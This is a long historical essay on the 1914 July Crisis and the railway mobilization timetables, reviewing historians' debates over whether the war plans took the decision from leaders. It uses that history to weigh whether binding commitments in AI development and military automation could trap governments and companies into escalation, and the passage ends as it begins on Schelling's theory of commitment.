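# The mobilization timetables of 1914 and hard-to-reverse commitments in AI

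## What mobilization meant in 1914, and the argument drawn from it

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb named Gavrilo Princip assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. By 4 August, every great power in Europe except Italy was fighting in the First World War. Historians call the five weeks of diplomatic crisis in between the July Crisis. In its last days the continental powers mobilized. They called up their reservists, equipped them and moved them by rail to assembly areas, on schedules that staff officers had drawn up in peacetime. A well-known account of the war's origins holds that governments lost control of events once these schedules were in motion.

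The same reasoning can apply to artificial intelligence. Companies sign long contracts for computing power, armed forces install defenses that react without a human order, and developers schedule new model releases well ahead. If any of these is hard enough to stop, the argument goes, the people in charge may end up in a war or a race they would not have chosen.

### How a mass army mobilized

In peacetime, a continental army was the core of a much larger wartime force. Young men were conscripted for a few years and then sent home, still liable to recall. In France, according to *1914 French mobilization*, a man who finished active service spent eleven years in the reserve, from age 24 to 34, then seven years in the Territorial Army and seven more in its reserve. The army could recall him until he was 48, but gave him only ten weeks of training in total over those years.

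When the order came, each man reported to his depot, where his regiment kept the uniforms, rifles and equipment for its wartime strength. In France, according to *A Popular History of The Great War*, trains carried the men to the depots, and other trains carried them to the frontier once they had joined their units. The army took over the railways as soon as the mobilization notices went up and used them only for troops and supplies. At the assembly areas, the regiments joined into larger formations that a general could command. France took seventeen days, from 2 to 18 August, to clothe, arm and move more than three million men.

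All of this had to be planned in advance. Seligmann (2019), in *Pre-war Military Planning*, traces how planning passed during the nineteenth century to general staffs, permanent bodies of officers who studied likely enemies and drew up campaign plans. Prussia's victories in the wars of German unification persuaded the other powers to copy its general staff.

Scheduling the railways was the most laborious part of mobilization planning. A stretch of track can carry only so many trains, a regiment is useless if its shells go to a different town, and the wagons have to come back empty for the next load. Moving one corps to another line therefore meant rescheduling the trains behind it. Governments also shaped the rail network to suit their general staffs. According to Ham's *War by train timetable*, Bismarck nationalized most German railways after 1879 to fit them to military demands, and Austria-Hungary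 and Russia followed. *A Popular History of The Great War* recounts that long pine sheds went up at German stations within hours of the order because every board had already been cut to size. The reservists who sheltered in them arrived by a timetable that every sergeant carried.

### The war plans

Germany faced an alliance between France to its west and Russia to its east. In a memorandum of December 1905, Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891, proposed a plan for fighting both. The German army would first go west through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization, and then cross Germany by train to meet the Russians. France came first because it was close, while Russia was slow to assemble its armies and had almost unlimited room to retreat, which ruled out a quick victory there. According to *Pre-war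 Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021), the plan gave a destination for every day, though nobody ever worked out its eastern half.

Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, kept the idea and changed the details. He spared the Netherlands, so that a blockaded Germany could go on trading through Dutch ports. This squeezed the advance into a narrower corridor, and he now had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège at the very start. In 1913 he also cancelled the Great Eastern Deployment, the staff's plan for sending the main army against Russia. From then on Germany had no current plan for a war in the east alone. (Historians argue about how far Schlieffen's memorandum was ever a working war plan. The army that marched in 1914 did go west through Belgium.)

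Russia had a similar but milder difficulty. A partial mobilization would call up only the four military districts concerned with Austria-Hungary, while a general mobilization would include the armies facing Germany. The partial version appealed to diplomats because it put pressure on Vienna without directly threatening Berlin, but the staff had not prepared it. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, the political scientist Van Evera (1984) describes how the government announced a partial mobilization on 28 July and then heard from its own generals that no such plan existed and that an improvised one would throw the railway timetables into confusion. General Sukhomlinov warned the Tsar that restoring normal conditions for any further call-up would take a long time, and General Yanushkevich told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that a general mobilization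 could not follow a partial one at all. Some historians suspect the generals of exaggerating, but Sazonov and the Tsar now had to choose between mobilizing everything and backing down.

Sukhomlinov's warning illustrates what the rest of the argument calls an exit cost, which is what a party loses by stopping or reversing a plan at a given moment. The day before the mobilization order goes out, the exit cost is close to nothing. A week later, half the army is on trains. If the government halts then, its men are neither at home nor in position, while its neighbor continues to mobilize.

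### From Sarajevo to Belgium

The dates below follow 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, an encyclopedia article by the historian Annika Mombauer, with Van Evera's times for the mobilization orders.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Princip kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. |
| 5 July | Count Hoyos brings Vienna's request for support to Berlin. Kaiser Wilhelm II promises it even if war with Russia follows (the "blank cheque"). |
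| 7 July | Austro-Hungarian ministers agree to provoke a war with Serbia by means of an ultimatum. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, objects. |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary delivers the ultimatum, with 48 hours to reply, while the French president is at sea on the way home from Russia. |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts almost every demand. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations. Russia sends out orders for preliminary military measures, and France begins its own. |
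| 26 July | Russia's "period preparatory to war" takes effect. Britain proposes a conference. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Austro-Hungarian guns bombard Belgrade. Russia orders partial mobilization. |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization at 6 p.m. |
| 31 July | Firm news of the Russian order reaches Berlin at 11:45 a.m.; Germany orders preliminary measures at 1 p.m. Austria-Hungary orders mobilization against Russia. |
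| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia. Germany and France order general mobilization. |
| 2 August | German troops invade Luxembourg (Van Evera puts this on 1 August). Germany sends Belgium an ultimatum. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium. Britain declares war on Germany. |

The first military orders on the list date from 25 July, four weeks after the murder. The continental powers then all ordered general mobilization within about two days, between the evening of 30 July and 1 August.

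The term "partial mobilization" causes confusion because sources apply it to different Russian measures. Some chronologies, such as LibreTexts' *July Crisis*, use it for those of 26 July. Van Evera separates the preliminary measures of 25–26 July from the partial mobilization of 29 July and the general mobilization of 30 July. His division is more useful because the three steps differed considerably in scale and in how threatening they looked from Berlin.

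### Mobilizing and attacking

In 1914, "mobilization" meant quite different things in different countries. Austria-Hungary issued its order on 31 July, but *July 31st, 1914* (2014), an entry in a day-by-day blog on the war, records that mobilization against Russia was to begin on 4 August, after the chief of staff had heard from his railway department. France mobilized but kept its troops ten kilometers back from the border to avoid an accidental clash that could make it look like the aggressor to the British.

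Russia's war plans were offensive, but its armies, too, could assemble and then wait behind their frontier. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, knew this. On 30 July he told the Prussian State Council that Russia's mobilization measures could not be compared with those of the western powers. Marc Trachtenberg, in H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), examines how heavily later historians relied on that remark. Some took it as an admission that Russia's general mobilization left time for talks. But by Van Evera's timings, the first rumors of the general order reached Berlin only very late that night, so Bethmann Hollweg was presumably speaking of the partial mobilization.

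Germany had no such interval. Its plan, in Van Evera's phrase, was one of "mobilization and attack". Special units of the standing army were to enter Luxembourg and Belgium straight after the order, long before the reservists had finished reporting. The advance depended on a railway junction controlled by the city of Liège, and the Germans needed to surprise the Belgians to capture its bridges and tunnels intact. But German mobilization would set off Belgian mobilization, which would strengthen the garrison. So once Germany gave the order, every day spent waiting for diplomacy would make the attack on Liège, the first operation of the war, harder.

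Moltke's staff guarded this part of the plan so closely that some of the men with the authority to order mobilization did not know what they would be ordering. Bethmann Hollweg and Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the navy office, did not know about this part, and the Kaiser may not have known either.

A misunderstanding by the German ambassador in London raised hopes that Britain might stay neutral, and the Kaiser asked Moltke whether the whole army could go east instead of west. Moltke refused. "The deployment of millions cannot be improvised," he said. He warned that an army sent east without preparation would be a disorganized mob with no supplies.

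### The argument in five premises

A. J. P. Taylor concluded from scenes like that one that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (*War by Timetable*, 1969). In *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, the historian Francis J. Gavin lays out the longer version of the argument that students of international relations use, then raises doubts about it. In that version, the plans were rigid, so leaders could hardly alter or reverse them once begun. The plans also interlocked, because when one country mobilized, its neighbors had to follow or risk defeat. Each side also gained by going first, which shortened the time for diplomacy. Gavin considers what this might imply for cyber weapons. Extending the argument to AI as a whole requires five premises.

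1. **Plans fixed in advance took the decision from leaders in 1914.** This is a historical claim. It requires more than that the plans were detailed or foolish. Leaders must have wanted something else, at some point when it still mattered, and the plans must have stopped them from getting it.

2. **A commitment that is costly to reverse can trap the party that made it.** Call this a commitment trap: because of an earlier commitment, a party carries out an action it would no longer choose if it were free. The premise is general and concerns one party at a time. A firm that finishes a building it no longer wants, because the penalty for cancelling is larger than the cost of finishing, fits it as well as a general staff does.

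3. **Such traps cause war when moving first pays or when plans interlock.** A trapped party may harm nobody except itself. For the trap to produce a war, something has to connect it to an opponent. One connection is an advantage to whoever strikes first, the subject of the theory of crisis stability. The other is interlock, where starting one plan forces or strongly presses the other side to start its own, as German mobilization did to Belgium.

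4. **AI development and military AI contain such commitments.** The candidates are of several kinds. A take-or-pay contract obliges a company to pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. A delegated response is a reaction to an attack or intrusion that a machine or a subordinate carries out under rules set beforehand, with no new decision by leaders. A deployment pipeline is the sequence of training, testing, release and adoption through which a model comes into use, and customers and investors may come to depend on its dates.

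5. **The likeness is close enough to support a forecast.** One can grant all the others and still doubt that a single crisis over a century ago gives any reason to expect a particular outcome now.

The second, third and fourth premises could hold even if Taylor was wrong about 1914, since other leaders might be trapped by their commitments even if the Kaiser was not. The argument would then have to rest on theory and on present facts about AI, without the historical precedent that makes it persuasive. If the fourth premise fails, the account of 1914 may be entirely right and still not apply to AI.

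Johnny Walker, an American submarine officer, gave an early statement of the military version of the argument in *On Robots and the Guns of August* (War on the Rocks, 2014). He argued that the United States and China had both planned for a war in which each side would first try to blind the other by destroying its command, communications and surveillance systems, and the side that did so promptly would keep the initiative. In his view, this might leave diplomats time for only a few phone calls, far less than the fourteen-day mobilization deadlines of 1914 allowed.

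Walker thought unmanned weapons made this worse by making it easier to start a war. A president who must risk American lives to open a war has a reason to ask first whether the interest at stake is worth it. If robots can deliver the opening strike, that reason disappears, even though the later phases of the war will still put many people in danger. Walker wanted unmanned systems built mainly for deterrence, defense and intelligence, but conceded that many systems designed for those purposes would also be useful in an attack.

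In Walker's scenario, the machines make leaders more willing to start a war, whereas in Taylor's account leaders are trapped by a timetable they wish to escape. Walker's essay is therefore mostly relevant to the third premise, the reward for moving first, and has little bearing on the difficulty of backing out. His argument doesn't depend on weapons that choose their own targets, and would also apply to remotely piloted aircraft.

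### Two kinds of escalation

Walker was writing about war, but much of the present worry about AI concerns a development race, and people tend to use "escalation" for both. In a military crisis, escalation means that states answer one another's moves with more forceful ones, up to open fighting. AI can be involved as an adviser to commanders, as part of a warning system or as a weapon that returns fire. In a development race, which need not lead to fighting, escalation means that companies or governments build and release more capable models sooner, spend more on them or test them less because their rivals are doing so.

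A commitment may drive one of these without affecting the other. A ten-year contract for computing power could push a company to train its next model early but have no effect on whether a collision between two warships leads to fighting. An automated air defense could turn that collision into a battle without speeding up anyone's research.

Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, describes decades of peacetime railway rivalry between France and Germany, and judges that even if the railways did not lead directly to war, they quickened the competition between states. This long race contributed to the five-week July Crisis through German fears about Russia. Russia's planned strategic railways threatened to wipe out Germany's advantage in speed within a few years, which made some in Berlin readier to risk a war in 1914 than to face one later. A race in AI could feed a military crisis in the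 same way, if a government came to believe that a rival's next models would put it permanently behind. Such fears could lead to war even if every contract and automated system could still be stopped.

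## Whether the timetables caused the war

If Taylor is right about the timetables, some government must have wanted to stop and been unable to. Historians have studied the last week of July 1914 almost hour by hour, and they know of at least four attempts by a ruler, minister or general to halt or redirect an army. The outcomes of those attempts are better evidence than any general theory of the war, but the theories still matter because they differ on what the people giving the orders wanted.

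### The case for the schedules

The belief that nobody chose the war is older than Taylor's book. According to Mombauer's *Guilt or Responsibility?* (2015), by the 1930s a conciliatory consensus that blamed impersonal forces instead of German leaders had replaced the verdict of the Versailles treaty. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister for the second half of the war, wrote in his memoirs that Europe "slithered over the brink".

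Taylor offered an explanation for this slide. In an illustrated history of the war (1963), he wrote that governments had got their way in earlier crises by bluff and threat, and that when the same methods failed in 1914 the statesmen became "prisoners of their own weapons". Mobilization was their biggest threat, and Germany, at least, could not mobilize without starting the war. Barbara Tuchman told a similar story in *The Guns of August* (1962), a bestseller on the war's first month. She wrote that the heads of state tried to back away at the last moment, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

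There is a strong case for this account. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a debate between the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who doubts Taylor's story, and two critics, the political scientist Dale Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker. Even Trachtenberg describes Germany's predicament much as Taylor would. Germany's plan to beat France first could work only while Russia was still assembling its armies, so a Russian general mobilization would lead more or less automatically to a German attack.

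About a week before the climax of the crisis, Bethmann Hollweg said that if war came, it would result from a hasty Russian mobilization before negotiations had a chance. Germany could then hardly negotiate, he said, because it would have to strike at once. On 30 July he told the Prussian State Council that "control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling".

These remarks support Taylor's argument less than they seem to. Bethmann Hollweg foresaw that a Russian mobilization would end the talks, yet he kept backing an Austrian policy that might well provoke one. He seems to have knowingly taken a risk rather than been trapped by the timetables. In his defense, he seems not to have known about the plan to seize Liège, so he may have expected a few more days than he had.

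Railways also put pressure on governments over years, separately from the timetables of one week. *War by timetable?* (Stevenson 1999) covers the railway race before 1914. According to Schuker, Russia had neglected its western strategic lines for about a decade, and in 1914 its army still needed forty days to meet its mobilization commitment to France. French loans were paying for new track, which the Russians expected to finish around 1917. On 6 July Bethmann Hollweg told his secretary, Kurt Riezler, that the extension of these railways into Poland made Germany's position untenable. This gave Germany a motive to risk a war early, but its government could still choose not to.

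### Whether Germany wanted the war anyway

The Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer argued, in books published in 1961 and 1969, that German leaders decided in early July to use the assassination to start a continental war. On his account, the generals were impatient to begin in the last days of the crisis, but Bethmann Hollweg held them back because, if Russia mobilized first, the German public would believe it was fighting in self-defense and Britain might stay out. If he was right, the Russian mobilization order was a pretext, and Germany would have gone to war without it.

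Fischer's best evidence comes from private diaries. When news of the Russian order reached Berlin, Admiral Müller wrote that the mood was "brilliant" and that the government had done very well in making Germany appear the victim of an attack. The Bavarian military attaché, General Wenninger, saw "beaming faces everywhere" in the War Ministry and people shaking hands in the corridors. Their mood suggests that they did not think a timetable had forced them into a war they dreaded.

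Trachtenberg checked Fischer's footnotes and found some of them badly wrong. For example, Fischer took Bethmann Hollweg's remark of 30 July about Russian mobilization as the chancellor's own opinion. The full minutes show that Bethmann was summarizing the Russian case, in places almost word for word as Sazonov had put it to the German ambassador the day before, and that he then listed objections to it.

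Trachtenberg also thinks Fischer selected the cheerful diaries and left out the gloomy ones. On 30 July the Kaiser wrote on a dispatch that a net had suddenly fallen over Germany's head. Moltke had pressed for war for years, but he predicted that it would wreck European civilization for decades, and his adjutant reported that he wept as he described how it would spread.

Schuker replies that a confidential diary is better evidence than a speech to the State Council, because Bethmann Hollweg had probably worded the speech so that it would get back to the Social Democrats. That is a fair objection to the speech, but it doesn't apply to the Kaiser's note, which was as private as the diaries.

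Trachtenberg and Schuker sometimes read the same document differently. On 18 July the head of the German Foreign Office, Gottlieb von Jagow, explained his policy in a letter to the ambassador in London. Trachtenberg stresses Jagow's hope that Russia, being unready for war, would let Austria-Hungary fight Serbia alone. Schuker stresses the end of the letter, where Jagow says that he does not want a preventive war but that Germany must not flinch if the occasion arises. Jagow hoped for a small war but was prepared to accept a large one, and many historians would now say much the same of his government.

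Copeland wants more precision than that. He asks how each government ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst, before the crisis began.

| Whose preferences | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, as Copeland understands Trachtenberg | War confined to the Balkans | Negotiated peace | No change | Continental war with allies | Continental war without allies |
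| Germany, according to Copeland | Continental war with allies | War confined to the Balkans | Negotiated peace | No change | Continental war without allies |
| France and Russia, as Copeland understands Trachtenberg | Negotiated peace | No change | War confined to the Balkans | Continental war with allies | Continental war without allies |

In the first row, Germany is playing chicken. It risks war because it hopes the other side will back down, but it would rather back down itself than fight. Copeland's own row describes what game theorists call deadlock, where one side prefers war to any deal on offer. Premise 1 depends on which row is right, because a schedule can trap a government that waits too long to back down, but not one that prefers war.

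Copeland rests his ranking on two puzzles. The first is that Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in the winter of 1912–1913, when Austria-Hungary and Russia faced each other with mobilized troops on their common border, but urged it on in July 1914. The second is that Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August although it did not expect to fight there for weeks. Its ultimatum of the previous afternoon had given Russia twelve hours to back down and threatened only mobilization. Copeland thinks the early declaration makes sense only if Germany feared that Russia and Austria-Hungary might still come to terms. On 31 July a German official had let slip that the government's one fear was that Russia would back down.

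The second puzzle is hard to explain if Germany's plans forced it into a war it did not want. But it concerns the final two days, after Russia had mobilized against Germany. For early July, Copeland relies on Riezler's diary, which records Bethmann Hollweg saying on 8 July that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting its opponents apart. Copeland infers from "still" that the chancellor preferred war, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one word in someone else's account of what he said.

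Copeland and Trachtenberg agree that mobilization schedules did not push the political leaders into war, and Copeland thanks Trachtenberg for disposing of the argument that they did.

### The Russian measures of 24 and 25 July

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) shifts attention to earlier decisions in Russia. At meetings on 24 and 25 July, before Austria-Hungary had declared war, the Russian government decided on far-reaching preparations short of mobilization. It ordered troops back to their quarters and put fortresses on a war footing so that a later mobilization could go faster. Clark thinks these steps made a general war much more likely.

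Trachtenberg agrees and points to the secrecy of the measures, which the Russians could have taken openly if they had thought them harmless. A Russian planning document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready. On 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day the French advised the Russians to announce that they were slowing their preparations but to continue them. General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, wrote after the war that everything following the decisions of 24 July was theater, though Trachtenberg thinks this goes too far.

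If Clark is right, the Russian ministers knowingly chose to hasten a possible war. Schuker doubts they were so bold. Relying mainly on the historian Dominic Lieven's work in Russian sources, he describes ministers who expected to lose a war. Their army and navy would be inferior until 1917 or 1918, and the agriculture minister, Krivoshein, told the meeting that no one in Russia wanted war. They advised Serbia to accept whatever it could without giving up its independence, asked Austria-Hungary for more time, and meant their military steps as a signal.

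Both descriptions can be true, since frightened people also send dangerous signals. How much of this Berlin could see matters more for the timetable argument. The best work on that question is Ulrich Trumpener's *War Premeditated?* (1976), which draws on the papers of the German army's secret service. It reports that the service's chief, Walter Nicolai, alerted his officers in the border districts on 25 July. His organization had "tension travelers", agents who went into Russia during a crisis and reported what they saw. One came back from a second round trip to Warsaw and said he had seen many troop trains going from Kiev toward the Austrian border. From 27 July, a new board at the General Staff compiled such reports, with a cutoff at four each afternoon.

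The first of these summaries contained a serious mistake, the assumption that Russia had already ordered mobilization in the Kiev and Odessa districts, which it did only two days later. The error came mostly from the German military attaché in St. Petersburg, whose French colleague sent Paris the same wrong news. Trumpener nevertheless concludes that, on the whole, the army leaders had more, and more accurate, information about Russian preparations than the published diplomatic papers suggest. He therefore finds their clamor for countermeasures a bit more understandable.

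Moltke complained on 28 July that the military situation was getting worse "from day to day". His own timetable had not started, but he was worried that the Russian one was reducing the head start his plan needed. By then the plans were certainly putting pressure on each other, which is the subject of premise 3. To test premise 1, we still need an example of someone who tried to back out of a plan.

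### The Tsar cancels and reorders mobilization

Tsar Nicholas II approved Russia's general mobilization on 29 July. That evening, officers were at the central telegraph office in St. Petersburg, about to send the order, when he changed his mind after receiving a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser. His chief of staff protested that mobilization could not be stopped, but Nicholas answered, according to Schuker, "stop it all the same". Russia halted the general mobilization and ordered a partial one against Austria-Hungary instead.

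So the Tsar could halt the largest mobilization in Europe with a telephone call, as long as he made it before the telegrams left. Doing so caused a delay of about a day, which the generals thought too long. The chief of staff, Yanushkevich, promised that once he had the order again he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to cancel it. On the afternoon of 30 July, Sazonov spent about an hour persuading the Tsar to renew the order. According to Schuker, he succeeded with the political argument that Germany had in effect already chosen war, so Russia had better be ready.

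When Germany demanded a halt a day later, on 31 July, Nicholas wired the Kaiser that stopping was now "technically impossible", but that his troops would take no provocative action while talks over Serbia continued. Schuker believes Russia could always have countermanded its mobilization. Perhaps it could have, if it had been willing to face Germany with its army in confusion, but reversing course had become much harder overnight. Russia's plan did allow a mobilized army to wait at the frontier, and Nicholas was offering to do that, but Germany could not risk letting it wait.

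### Bethmann Hollweg's appeal to Vienna

At about three in the morning on 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg telegraphed Vienna to insist on a negotiated settlement. He wrote that Germany refused to let its ally drag it into a world war "wantonly and without regard to our advice". The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade and some territory as a pledge, then stop while the powers mediated.

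Trachtenberg calls this one of the most dramatic episodes of the crisis and is puzzled that Clark leaves it out. It is also hard to reconcile with Copeland's view that the German civilians never wavered in wanting a continental war. He would have to treat the telegram as an attempt to make Germany look peaceful.

No railway timetable prevented Austria-Hungary from accepting the proposal to halt. It had declared war on Serbia and shelled Belgrade, but its army could not invade until about 12 August, so it had nearly two weeks to hold back. Halting would have damaged its prestige and perhaps ended its hope of destroying Serbia as a rival. The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Count Berchtold, did not want that, and he put off his reply.

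While Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to show restraint, Moltke urged it to mobilize against Russia at once and promised German support. Berchtold is supposed to have asked, "Who rules in Berlin?" That night Bethmann Hollweg sent a further appeal and then suspended it, explaining that the General Staff's news of Russian preparations left too little time. This is the closest the July Crisis came to Tuchman's picture of soldiers pulling statesmen forward. But the chancellor still had the authority to press his ally. He gave up because he believed the reports about Russia and because the one threat that might have moved Vienna, leaving it to face Russia alone, would have broken Germany's only important alliance.

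### The Kaiser's order to turn east

Late in the afternoon of 1 August, just after the German mobilization order was signed, the Kaiser asked to send the whole army east, which Moltke said was impossible. The German ambassador in London had seemed to report that Britain would keep France neutral.

An infantry division at Trier was due to enter Luxembourg that evening to secure the railways there, and the Kaiser had an aide telephone orders for it to halt. Moltke was so upset that he refused to sign the written version. A small advance party had already crossed the border and had to come back. Around eleven that night the Kaiser learned from a message from King George V that there had been no British offer, and he told Moltke to do as he liked. Schuker takes the episode as proof that the timetable did not bind the Kaiser, because Moltke had to obey. That is true of Luxembourg, but the main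 deployment toward France went ahead as planned, since Moltke persuaded the Kaiser that troops could move east only after they had finished assembling in the west.

General Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the General Staff's railway section, took Moltke's claim that the army could not turn east as an insult to his old department. In 1925 he published a book with charts to show that the railways could have managed it. According to Tuchman's account of the book, with notice on 1 August, four of the seven western armies could have been on the eastern front by the 15th, leaving three to defend against France. Staabs made these calculations on paper more than ten years later, without the pressure of a Russian advance. Getting men to a railhead in East Prussia is also easier than providing them with food, shells and a plan of campaign there. Still, his figures suggest that "impossible" was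 too strong a word.

Moltke himself was responsible for the missing campaign plan. Trumpener notes that the eastern deployment plan, which the General Staff dropped early in 1913, had provided for a war in which France stayed neutral at the start, almost exactly the situation the Kaiser believed he was in. Adolf Gasser, a Swiss historian, argued that dropping the plan showed Moltke had already decided to attack both countries. Trumpener objects that this evidence is circumstantial, and a simpler explanation is that the staff saw no point in updating a plan for something it thought would never happen. Whatever the reason, the German government had limited its own options eighteen months earlier, through a planning decision made when there was no crisis.

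The Kaiser, who had signed the mobilization order shortly before, wanted a war with Russia alone instead of with both Russia and France. He was not trying to keep the peace. Admiral Müller recorded Moltke's reaction in the room as "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well". Copeland reads this as a confession that Moltke was afraid of peace. It could also be sarcasm from a man who saw his life's work being undone, though the two readings are close.

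The episode does show that the plan limited which war Germany could fight. Trachtenberg thinks Britain would probably have stayed out if Germany had left France and Belgium alone, and the British prime minister told the Germans as much. With a usable plan for fighting only in the east, Germany might have started a smaller war.

### Conrad's army in the wrong place

Austria-Hungary had tried to build some flexibility into its plans. One group of divisions would always go to Galicia, the province facing Russia, and a smaller one to the Serbian border. The chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, could send a third group of about a dozen divisions to the Serbian border if he had only Serbia to fight, or to Galicia if Russia joined the war.

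Conrad kept sending the third group south while signs of Russian intervention piled up. Moltke asked him at the last minute to use his main strength against Russia rather than spread it over a simultaneous attack on Serbia, but the Austrians refused. Trachtenberg mentions this exchange in a note on how poorly the two allies had coordinated. On 31 July Conrad finally asked his railway staff to turn the third group around. They told him that reversing trains already on the move would cause chaos on the lines that were about to carry the Galician armies. The least bad solution was to let the troops continue to the Serbian border, get out, wait for the tracks to clear, and then board again for Galicia.

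Most of the third group began leaving the Serbian front from about 18 August and reached Galicia around the end of the month, when the battles there were already going badly. Part of the force was held up fighting the Serbs and came later still. The group helped little in Serbia and arrived too late to do much in Galicia.

Of the four episodes, this is the clearest case of a railway timetable stopping a commander from doing what he wanted. Conrad had full authority to change the plan, and his railway staff told him how, but the change left him without a quarter of his army for about three weeks. This episode has the least to do with why the war began, though, because Austria-Hungary had already been at war for three days by 31 July. The historian Norman Stone thought that Conrad used the railways as an excuse afterwards, and that the real trouble was his determination to punish Serbia first.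 If Stone is right, the timetable only made an earlier bad decision harder to correct.

### Why the threat of war also produced the talks

One argument is that negotiations were making progress until Russia's general mobilization ended them. Trachtenberg calls this argument powerful and largely correct, but explains that it is limited, since governments had begun to negotiate seriously because the armies had begun to move.

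Until 29 July the Germans assumed that Russia was bluffing, so they had no reason to restrain Austria-Hungary. Within hours of Russia's announcement of partial mobilization that day, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was writing to Vienna to urge restraint. Many historians give more of the credit to Grey, who warned Germany the same day that Britain would probably not stay out. Bethmann Hollweg had both pieces of news that night. Grey grew bolder as the danger increased. On 31 July he offered to back any reasonable German proposal, and to tell France and Russia that if they rejected it Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. Luigi Albertini, the Italian editor who wrote the classic three-volume history of the crisis, thought that Grey had probably not drafted this offer when Berlin learned of the Russian general mobilization.

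Taking the mobilizations out of July 1914 would therefore also take away most of the motive for the diplomacy, so you can't assume the diplomacy would have carried on for another week. Trachtenberg calls credibility and risk two sides of a coin. A military step that involves no sacrifice or risk convinces nobody. One that is dangerous enough to be convincing may persuade the other side to make a deal, or it may persuade them that their enemy will never be easier to fight than now. He thinks nobody could have known beforehand which effect would be stronger, and that Bethmann Hollweg felt both on the night of 29–30 July.

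This is a serious objection to Taylor, who treats the schedules as an outside force that disrupted politics. But more of his argument survives than his critics admit. Russia's partial mobilization frightened Bethmann Hollweg into negotiating, and its general mobilization a day later ended the negotiations. In principle, Russia could have stayed at partial mobilization for a week and kept the pressure on while Grey and the Germans tried to persuade Vienna.

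Russia's military planning made a moderate threat difficult. Sazonov's generals warned that a partial mobilization would wreck a later general one. If they were right, every day spent on the partial version left Russia more exposed to Germany. Schuker adds that the military staff had failed to mention this problem when ministers approved partial mobilization in principle on 25 July.

Trachtenberg grants that the Russian order cut diplomacy short. Schuker rejects even this, protesting that it takes us back to the railway timetables: "Half a century of scrupulous research vanishes down the drain." In his view the order of the mobilizations hardly mattered, because a mobilized Russia could have waited for weeks and Germany was never going to let it. He may be right about Germany, but it is odd to say that the sequence hardly mattered when the German plan depended on how far Russia had got.

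### What historians accept and what they still dispute

Few specialists now defend Taylor's version as it stands. Trachtenberg, Copeland and Schuker agree on little else, but all three deny that politicians lost control of the decision because of the schedules. Herwig's *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* compares the main theories with the evidence and reaches a similar conclusion. Small groups of men in each capital deliberately chose war as a move in a competition they thought they understood, and although the system worked as they intended, it had effects none of them expected.

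Fischer's strongest claims have not lasted either. Mombauer reports that few historians ever fully accepted his claim of a premeditated war of conquest. In 1988 Fischer said he had never claimed that Germany planned the war long in advance, which surprised readers of his second book. After his death, historians still broadly agreed that Germany and Austria-Hungary bore the largest share of responsibility, and by the eve of the centenary most also accepted that Russia and France had been willing to risk war. Williamson, Levy and Vasquez (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, describe the old picture of German guilt as eroding, with Germany still central to any explanation but now alongside other powers.

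On this evidence, premise 1 is false as Taylor stated it, but a weaker version is true. The war plans removed the options between war and peace, but they did not take the choice between the two away from leaders who were trying to choose peace. Russia could not safely threaten Austria-Hungary alone, Germany could not readily fight Russia alone, and once Russia had mobilized in full, Germany could not wait without giving up its plan. Most of these options were missing because of decisions that officers had made in peacetime, and the civilians did not discover that some were missing until the last week of July.

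How much weight this deserves depends on disputes that historians have not settled. Heinrich August Winkler assigns Germany the main but not the sole guilt, while Thomas Nipperdey considered the Russian mobilization as decisive as the German blank cheque. If Copeland is right about what Berlin wanted, the missing options hardly mattered, because Germany would not have used them. On Trachtenberg's account, another day or two might have changed the outcome.

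Trachtenberg raises a further difficulty, which nobody has solved. The timetables could have prevented a settlement only if one was within reach. On 27 July Sazonov talked of building Austria-Hungary a "golden bridge", some way to punish Serbia while sparing its sovereign rights. Historians still do not know what he was prepared to offer, and hardly anyone in any capital seems to have worked out the terms.

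## Commitment: when binding oneself helps and when it traps

By 1914 the general staffs had left their governments with few options. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that having fewer options can be an advantage, and that a shrewd negotiator may give some up on purpose. If he was right, premise 2 needs careful handling, because a commitment that traps a government in one crisis may have made its rival back down in another.

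### How giving up options can pay

In Schelling's example, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He would like to pay only $16,000, but the seller knows both figures and won't believe him if he says that is his limit. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

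Schelling saw the same tactic in ordinary politics. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks until the officials cannot accept a low offer even if they want to. A government sends negotiators whose position only the legislature can change, when the legislature will not meet during the talks.

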